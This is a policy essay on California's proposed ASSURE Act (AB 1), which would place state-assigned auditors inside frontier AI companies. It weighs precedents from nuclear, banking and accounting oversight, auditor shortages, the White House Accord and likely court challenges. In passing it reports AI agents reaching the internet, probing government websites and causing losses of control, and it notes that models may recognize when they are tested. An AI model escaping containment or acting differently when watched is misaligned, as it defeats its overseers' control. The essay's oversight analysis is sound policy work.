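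The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Federal rules require plants to give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and they forbid staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. A California bill could borrow most of the wording of these rules, which is more precise than anything the AI companies have promised.

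A resident inspector comes to the plant every day and learns what is normal there. The inspector may therefore ask why a pump that usually needs two repairs a year has needed six, when a visitor would see only that the pump works.

But officials who work on site can still miss a failure. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of derivatives trades in 2012, while the OCC had about 65 examiners on site. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had omitted data about the trading unit from its reports and that the OCC had failed to notice. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner. The acid had been leaking for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant.

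Working closely with a company can also make supervisors too deferential, a problem known as regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its failures. He found that staff deferred to the banks they supervised and hesitated to speak up at the Fed. One person told him that capture could set in within three weeks. These supervisors were public officials whom no bank could dismiss, so independent pay and selection do not remove the problem.

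The usual way to keep auditors from growing too close to a company is to rotate them. The OCC moves the lead examiners of large banks after five years, and NRC inspectors may normally stay at one plant for up to seven. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they supervised, whereas AB 1405 lets an AI auditor apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. AI models can become outdated in months, so five years is a very long time for an auditor to work with the same people. One or two years might be better, with staggered departures so that some auditors always remember the last incident. However, Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation achieves little when the company picks the replacement.

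Pooled fees also carry a risk when few companies pay into the pool, because the overseer then depends on each one for a large share of its revenue. Before 2008, American lenders could change regulators by changing their legal form, and Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That agency depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later. If eight AI developers paid equal shares into a California pool, each would provide 12.5 percent. The law should therefore fix the fees and prevent companies from switching to a more lenient overseer.

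### Accountants after Enron

Financial auditing is the closest example of a large private profession in which companies choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. Any Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts risked losing both kinds of income.

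Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It prohibited auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and designing financial computer systems. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, and the partner in charge must leave the audit after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

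Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress left that requirement out. The act did create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audits. In 46 percent of the audits the board reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but the finding suggests that the act did not solve the problem of audit quality.

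Credit ratings give a more direct sign that payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. An AI auditor with two or three possible clients would have a lot of business at stake with each.

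California could copy the ban on auditors providing other services to the companies they audit, without waiting for a mandate. Goodfire is supposed to help OpenAI debug its training runs as well as assess them. Accenture, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Either relationship may be honest, but Andersen's consulting work for Enron also seemed acceptable until Enron failed.

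The accounting overseer also needed protection from the firms it inspected. KPMG, one of the world's four largest audit firms, hired several of the overseer's employees, obtained confidential lists of the audits the overseer planned to inspect, and revised some of its work before the inspectors came. A California team that re-checked AI audits would have to keep secret which audits it had chosen and restrict its staff's moves to jobs with the auditors.

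### Are there enough auditors?

California's registry does not have to open until December 2027, so there is no official count of qualified AI auditors, but METR's size gives some idea of the shortage. It lists 25 technical staff, and its team at Anthropic has six people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer that she wanted METR to be many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find enough people, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026).

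Low pay does not explain this. METR advertised a research post, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates. Ottenheimer found a post in computer forensics at $402,048 to $578,583. METR says on its careers page that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI laboratories. But the laboratories can also offer shares in the company, which an independent auditor cannot match, and they have the most interesting models to work on. A state agency would struggle to match even the salaries, since California pays its governor less than the middle of METR's range for a researcher.

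A mandate would still need fairly few people. Six auditors at each of eight developers would make 48, and a re-checking team might add a dozen. At an average salary of $400,000, those 60 people would cost $24 million a year. If each developer paid $5 million into a pool, $16 million would remain for computing, tests and other costs.

Good tests can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require software flaws unknown to the public, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each and for which he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

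Not all 60 people need to understand frontier models deeply. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the necessary talent already exists at organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and at cybersecurity and accounting firms, but no system requires its use. This seems too optimistic about organizations like METR, given what Barnes said about hiring, but right about the cybersecurity and accounting firms. An experienced forensic investigator can tell whether a log is complete. If each team of six needed two specialists in frontier models, eight developers would need 16, fewer than METR alone employs.

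Other governments will compete for the same people. The Illinois audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already give qualified outside evaluators adequate access. A California law passed on the normal schedule in 2027 would take effect on the same day as the Illinois requirement. The two states could ease the shortage by accepting each other's audits, if Illinois would accept auditors assigned by California.

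Auditors also have to protect developers' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, and treated both incidents as near misses. Ottenheimer estimated that the stolen credits were worth about $600,000 and wrote that nobody noticed for three weeks. An organization with a few dozen employees would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service if it held the secrets of several AI developers.

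### Starting now or waiting

The argument for waiting is based on these shortages and the immature science. A rushed mandate could fill the market with auditors who can do little more than complete a checklist, and the public might trust their certificates. It could also favour the few existing organizations. Officials who had to assign auditors before they could judge them might choose worse ones than the companies would.

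*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by someone worried about human extinction, makes the harsher objection that outside evaluation, a favourite project of the AI safety community, has ended up mostly serving AI companies. One reader replied that evaluators make binding laws easier to pass, because legislators can require companies to work with organizations that already exist. The Illinois law gives this reply some support. But the essay's objection would be stronger if a mandate let developers choose their auditors, because a company could then present a favourable report from a friendly firm as proof that it had obeyed the law.

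Supporters of starting audits now can point to SB 53. Legislators postponed its audits until 2030 so that the profession could grow, then removed them altogether, which took away the best reason for accounting and cybersecurity firms to train people for the work. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use, partly because it paid properly. But those audit firms already existed, and good pay cannot produce an experienced AI researcher within a year.

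It is probably better to start soon by checking the companies' conduct, because investigators from other fields can do much of that work. Judgments about what a model might do in the future could wait until there are more specialists and better methods.

State assignment of auditors, pooled pay and re-checks of their work should not wait. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Even after Enron, Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their accountants. The accountants had a large business to defend by then, which AI auditors do not yet have.

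## December 2026: the ASSURE Act, the federal voluntary plan and the objections

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the California Legislature's new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, or AB 1. The bill would require large frontier developers to admit outside auditors assigned by the state. Four days earlier, the White House had announced that six AI companies would hire outside auditors before the end of the year. Opponents can therefore argue that AB 1 would force the companies to do something they have already agreed to do.

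### What AB 1 would require

The bill covers every company that trains the most advanced AI models, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, but its strictest duties apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 for a year. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale would easily exceed this spending threshold but would not meet SB 53's revenue test. Washenko (2026) noted in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that AB 1 would also extend state rules further into model development.

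Research spending is harder to check than revenue. A company has to decide which salaries and chips count as frontier research, and one just over the threshold has a reason to count fewer. The auditors, whom the bill calls evaluators, could check the figures, but only after the company had accepted that it qualified as large. State officials would need a way to examine the accounts of a company that reported spending below the threshold, such as $90 million.

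The bill would have a more serious gap if it kept SB 53's definition of a frontier model. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that definition's computing threshold, so a duty to assess "frontier models" would not apply to them. If they included the company's best model, an evaluator embedded at Anthropic could have no legal right to examine it. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendation on the definitions by 1 January 2027, early enough for legislators to amend the bill.

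SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews a model before using it extensively inside the company. AB 1 would require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they used a model internally, and again before release. The company would still carry out the assessment and judge the result, but an evaluator with access to the assessment could object before employees gave the model any real work, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

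Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 24 hours, and the bill would widen the definition of these incidents to cover the losses of control of summer 2026. If lives were at imminent risk, developers would have one hour to tell an authority. An hour leaves no time for lawyers to negotiate the wording, so a company would need someone on duty who could send a report without the chief executive's permission. Nuclear plants already manage a similar deadline under federal rules, which require operators to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency.

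OES could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials could also stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Officials would probably use emergency orders more often to get information than to contain an incident or stop training. With this power, OES could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its agents' logs in July, instead of waiting until late August for the company's fuller account of the Hugging Face attack.

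Bauer-Kahan's summary does not say what the evaluators may examine, who receives their reports, who pays them, or what a company risks by keeping them out. If that risk is too small, the other three questions may not matter. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.01 percent of the annual research budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on research. If refusing an evaluator counted as a single violation, such a company could simply pay the fine and keep the evaluator out. A penalty for each day of refusal, or a ban on releasing new models until the evaluator was admitted, would be much harder to ignore.

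### How the bill differs from the November report

AB 1 goes further than GovOps did in two ways. Bauer-Kahan cut the recommended reporting deadline from 48 hours to 24, and her bill has the state assign the auditors, which GovOps had only advised the state to consider. The evidence from Gujarat supports state assignment.

The bill is narrower in other respects. GovOps wanted baseline standards for all AI developers, but AB 1 applies only to frontier developers. Although the bill's title refers to safety standards, the duties in the summary are mostly to assess, report and admit evaluators, and none sets a limit on acceptable risk. Unless the full bill or another law sets one, an evaluator might have to judge a company partly by the company's own thresholds. OES's orders are also tied to critical safety incidents, so if an evaluator found a badly designed monitor before an incident, there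 might be nobody with the power to order a repair.

Some of the missing parts are in bills that senators introduced the same day. Their package would put a moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) counted more than a dozen AI bills, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control.

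Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would depend most on auditors. It would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers, and to have those reports independently verified (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). It would also limit the share of computing that the five fastest-moving laboratories could spend on self-improvement, with OES adjusting the limits every quarter (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors the bill with Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, the two groups that also sponsor AB 1.

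It would make sense for AB 1's evaluators to verify those reports, because the categories are easy to manipulate. Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in software. It could call the work risk reduction, because the model will look for weaknesses in the company's own safeguards, or research, because the same skill makes the next model a better programmer. Under a cap, the company would prefer the first label. An evaluator who had talked to the team could judge the choice better than a state official who had only the report.

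### The White House Accord

President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The pact is voluntary, but Trump called it "almost a constitution", according to an Associated Press report published by KQED, *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto that year's state bills. At the time, the law firm WilmerHale described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

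The pact was given deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before there is a common standard for them to apply.

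"Internal controls" is an accounting term for the procedures that keep an organization's work in order, such as a rule that two managers must approve a payment. At an AI company, a control might require a second person's approval before anyone connects a model under test to the internet. An auditor can check whether staff follow the rule, and after the summer of 2026 that would be worth doing. But a company could have excellent controls and still release a dangerous model if the managers who approved it had set a poor threshold.

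| | ASSURE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every company that meets the bill's thresholds | Six companies that agreed to |
| Who sets the standard | Legislators set the duties; a Senate package would add safety standards | Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January 2027 |
| Who picks the auditor | The state | The company |
| Who reads the auditor's report | Open | The company; no law gives anyone else a right to it |
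| What follows a failure | Emergency orders from OES; SB 53 already lets the Attorney General sue for penalties | No penalty under the Accord itself |
| When auditors could start | January 2028, on the normal schedule | By 31 December 2026 |

The last row is the best argument for the Accord. The Accord could put auditors in six companies a full year before AB 1 took effect, and perhaps sooner than any legislature could. It can also cover offices and data centres in every state, and nobody is likely to challenge it in court. It may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside assessors, but it could do more at a company that has never let one in.

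The Accord is weak because a company can leave it, or fulfil its promise by hiring a friendly auditor for a brief assignment. It has one indirect legal consequence, because federal and state laws prohibit companies from deceiving the public. If a company advertised an audit that had not taken place, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could sue it for that statement, much as Bonta has accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. A company that quietly abandoned the Accord would be harder to sue.

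California can use the federal plan. If the standards that appear in January are good, legislators could write them into AB 1 as a minimum, and the state's evaluators could check whether the six companies are keeping their promise to the President.

### The case against state oversight

Many founders and investors want no regulation. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, KQED found them "ebullient" about the White House's approach. Most would never deal with an evaluator, because a start-up that builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. They could still suffer if their suppliers released models later or charged more.

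The cost would be heaviest, relative to size, for the smallest laboratories that AB 1 counts as large. If every company paid $5 million a year for its evaluators, the fee would be 5 percent of a $100 million research budget but 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one. Employees would also lose time to interviews and searches for records. A laboratory that spends $95 million might decide not to grow, to avoid being counted as large. Legislators can fix most of this by charging in proportion to research spending. At 0.1 percent, the company with the $100 million budget would pay $100,000 and the one with the $10 billion budget would pay $10 million.

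A better objection is that AB 1 could delay research. During a training run, a company saves many copies of a model, and researchers want to try them long before the run ends. If the bill required a new risk assessment for each copy, staff could spend more time on paperwork than on research, including research to make the model safer. A slower company might also lose customers to a more reckless competitor that the law didn't reach. However, the bill would require the developer to make the assessment, and its summary lists no requirement that the state or an evaluator approve it. Legislators could also let a few researchers test a new copy inside a closed system without a full assessment, and require one before the company gave the model to the rest of its staff or connected it to anything important.

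An order to stop training would cause a more expensive delay. The company would still have to pay for thousands of rented chips while they sat idle, and officials may be wrong to order the pause. Companies do survive such pauses, though. KQED has reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models after agents probed US government websites in unexpected ways. But a company can end its own pause when it likes and could not end one ordered by OES, so AB 1 should give it a quick way to challenge the order before a judge. AB 1 should also make the order lapse after some days unless officials renew it with reasons.

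Companies can also object to the deadlines, because a report written within 24 hours will contain mistakes that plaintiffs may use against them in a lawsuit. The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive deals with this problem by having companies send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. California could copy these stages and provide that an honest error in the first report is not a violation.

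The security objection is stronger against AB 1 than against the voluntary agreements. A company that invites auditors can screen them and refuse anyone it distrusts, but under AB 1 the state would choose who sees its unreleased models. The evaluators' organizations may also be easier to hack than the laboratories, as the theft of METR's access key suggests. Admitting six more people adds little risk at a company with thousands of employees, except that evaluators would see the work of many teams, while most employees see only their own. The companies should have a right to background checks and to object to a particular person for a specific reason. An official should decide on each objection, because otherwise the company would in effect be choosing its evaluators. The evaluators should also work on the company's premises and take no confidential material away.

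Federal officials have made the argument about conflicting state rules most forcefully. In the executive order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws, Trump complained that a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes would burden start-ups most. AB 1 would make the patchwork slightly worse. California, New York and Illinois now define a critical safety incident in the same words, which would no longer be true if California alone changed its definition. The deadlines would differ too, since New York's law allows 72 hours. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, while California would have evaluators on site.

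A company can usually meet different deadlines by following the shortest one, and can send the same report to all three states. Duplicate audits would be more burdensome, so the states should accept each other's audits where they cover the same requirements. SB 53 already lets OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. California legislators have also dealt with this problem as the higher level of government, when they used SB 53 to override city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

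A single federal law with compulsory, independent audits would be better than three state laws, but opponents of the state patchwork have not passed one, which weakens their argument. Irene Liu, director of Stanford Law School's AI Initiative, told Focal News that California feels the need to regulate "because the federal government is not taking any steps". Ziosi and her co-authors add that a state experiment can produce evidence for a later national policy, which works only if the state is free to experiment.

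The most uncomfortable objection is that AB 1 might create false confidence. CalMatters observed in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. A model may recognize that it is being tested, and an evaluator may miss something important. Customers and politicians would still be more likely to assume that a company was safe if it had a state-assigned evaluator on site. If OES had relied on an evaluator's favourable report for a year, it might be slow to announce that the report was wrong, because its officials would have their own reputations to protect.

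This is a good reason for evaluators to publish what they did not examine, and for a separate team to re-check a sample of their work. It is a weak reason to prefer the Accord, because under it a company could advertise that it had passed an audit by a firm it chose. The present system also creates false confidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a published framework and a monitoring system, but the public learned from neither that the company's agents had reached the internet in May.

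Finally, opponents warn that AI companies will leave. Newsom counted 32 leading AI companies in California almost nine months after SB 53 took effect, but that is weak evidence that they would stay under AB 1, which would cost them far more than SB 53 does. Large organizations also move slowly. A whole laboratory is unlikely to leave its engineers, customers and investors to avoid half a dozen evaluators, but it could more easily move one team. If AB 1 applied only to work done in California, a developer could keep its most advanced unreleased model in an office in Texas or London. The state would then be unable to monitor the model that most needed oversight, even though no company had left. Whether California could prevent this is partly a legal question.

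### Could AB 1 survive in court?

Trump's 2025 order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order could not cancel those laws, because under the US Constitution it takes federal law, not just the President's wishes, to override a state law. Congress would have to pre-empt California, either expressly or by passing a law that AB 1 contradicted. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

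The White House Accord probably doesn't pre-empt AB 1 either. The closest precedent for the federal side is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, and the Supreme Court struck down the law because it interfered with agreements the President had made with foreign governments. The Accord is an agreement with American companies about their own conduct, so it lacks the connection to foreign policy that the decision relied on.

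Congress could still limit how much of AB 1 takes effect. On 19 November 2026, the day after California published its recommendations, members of both parties released an outline for a national AI safety law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If Congress set only minimum requirements, as Newsom has asked, AB 1 could impose stricter ones. If it set a single national standard, much of AB 1 might be void, even where the national standard was weaker.

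Compelled speech is a more immediate risk. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, though courts usually let it require them to disclose plain facts about a product or service. Becerra was California's attorney general when the Supreme Court ruled against the state in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), over notices the state required pregnancy clinics to display. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and extremism.

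A requirement to report incidents should survive a First Amendment challenge, because the time of a break-in and the number of records taken are facts. Required risk assessments are more open to challenge because they involve opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court ruled that California probably could not make online companies assess whether their services exposed children to harmful material and plan to reduce the danger. Those reports were confidential, so confidentiality alone would not protect AB 1's requirement. California could answer that the NetChoice law made companies judge other people's lawful speech, whereas AB 1 would make them test whether a product can attack a computer network or help someone grow a virus. That difference is real, but it is clearest for hacking by agents and less clear when the danger lies in the text of an answer.

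Inspection without a warrant could be the hardest problem, and having the state assign the evaluator makes it harder. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches by the government. A company that hires its own auditor consents to the search, but an evaluator whom the state assigns and the company cannot refuse would probably count as acting for the state.

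Courts allow inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court noted that it had recognized only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels. AI development has a much shorter history of regulation than hotels do, although the scale of the danger might sway a court. The Court also said that a business must normally have a chance to contest a demand for its records before a neutral decision-maker, without being penalized for asking. AB 1 could meet this requirement by letting a developer contest a demand within a day or two, while requiring it to preserve the records in the meantime.

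AI companies could also object that a permanently embedded evaluator takes their property. They would surely cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California took farm owners' property by letting union organizers enter for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and would have to pay for it. The Court made an exception for health and safety inspections, especially where a business accepts them in return for a licence or permit, and evaluators resemble safety inspectors far more than union organizers. But nuclear plants accept resident inspectors as licensed operators, and AB 1's summary mentions no licence for AI developers. A bill that made inspection a condition of a state permit, such as one to train models above a certain capability, would have a firmer legal basis but would be much harder to pass.

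California has more power to regulate products sold in the state than conduct outside it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same logic, California could probably forbid a company to sell a model to Californians unless it had assessed the model's risks, wherever it was trained. The state's authority over a model that never enters California is weaker. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that California could not make its residents pay artists a royalty when they sold art outside the state.

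Most leading AI developers have headquarters in California, so the state can regulate what they do there. To discourage them from moving their most advanced work elsewhere, legislators could bar a large developer from selling any model in the state unless it admits evaluators wherever it uses its unreleased models. Lawyers would fight over whether selling a chatbot in Los Angeles gave California a sufficient interest in a laboratory in Texas. The state's best answer would be that AI agents being tested anywhere can reach the computer systems of a Californian hospital.

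These objections are reasons to draft AB 1 carefully, not to abandon it. If each part of the law can stand alone, a judge could suspend the evaluator provisions without ending the incident reports and whistleblower protections.

### Becerra's pledge and the bill's next steps

Becerra takes office on 4 January 2027. In November he said AI companies should not be allowed to "grade their own safety", as Newsroom America reported, and that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". He spoke before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, so he has endorsed independent verification but not her version of it. His position on the bill's state-assigned evaluators will show how far that support goes, since a developer that hired its own auditor could also call that verification.

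His promise to act in January will be hard to keep through legislation alone. Under California's constitution, legislators normally can't hear a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, which for AB 1 is about 7 January. The bill then has to pass policy committees, the appropriations committee and a floor vote in the Assembly, and go through the same stages in the Senate by mid-September. Becerra would have until about mid-October to sign it.

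The appropriations committees may be the greatest danger to AB 1. They can stop a bill because of its cost to the state, often with little public explanation, and between them they held back SB 813 and AB 1405 for months. Legislators weakened SB 53 as it left the Assembly's appropriations committee. AB 1 would require officials to assign evaluators, and OES would need staff to judge incident reports and write emergency orders at short notice. If fees from the companies covered these costs, the committees would have less reason to object.

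Opponents may also offer to accept one bill in exchange for changes to another. Legislators showed interest in a "comprehensive" set of safeguards after questioning AI executives in October (Leathley (2026), *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*), but they are unlikely to pass more than a dozen AI bills intact. A company that fears a limit on its computing might accept evaluators in exchange for a weaker SB 27. Legislators could also give up the evaluators to save the limit, which would leave nobody inside the companies to verify it. The two bills' shared sponsors have good reason to keep them together.

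A law that passes on this schedule would take effect on 1 January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, or 54 members of the Assembly and 27 senators. SB 53 received 59 and 29 votes, so a two-thirds vote is possible, but that bill no longer included audits by then. The supply of evaluators would also limit an early start. GovOps does not have to publish its criteria for recognizing verification organizations until May 2027, or open the auditor registry until December 2027. OES could receive faster incident reports long before then, so legislators could make the reporting requirement effective immediately and delay the evaluator requirement until the state had evaluators to assign.

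If AB 1 stalls in 2027, legislators can take it up again in 2028, the second year of the session. If it passed that year, it would normally take effect in January 2029, a year after Illinois begins to require audits.
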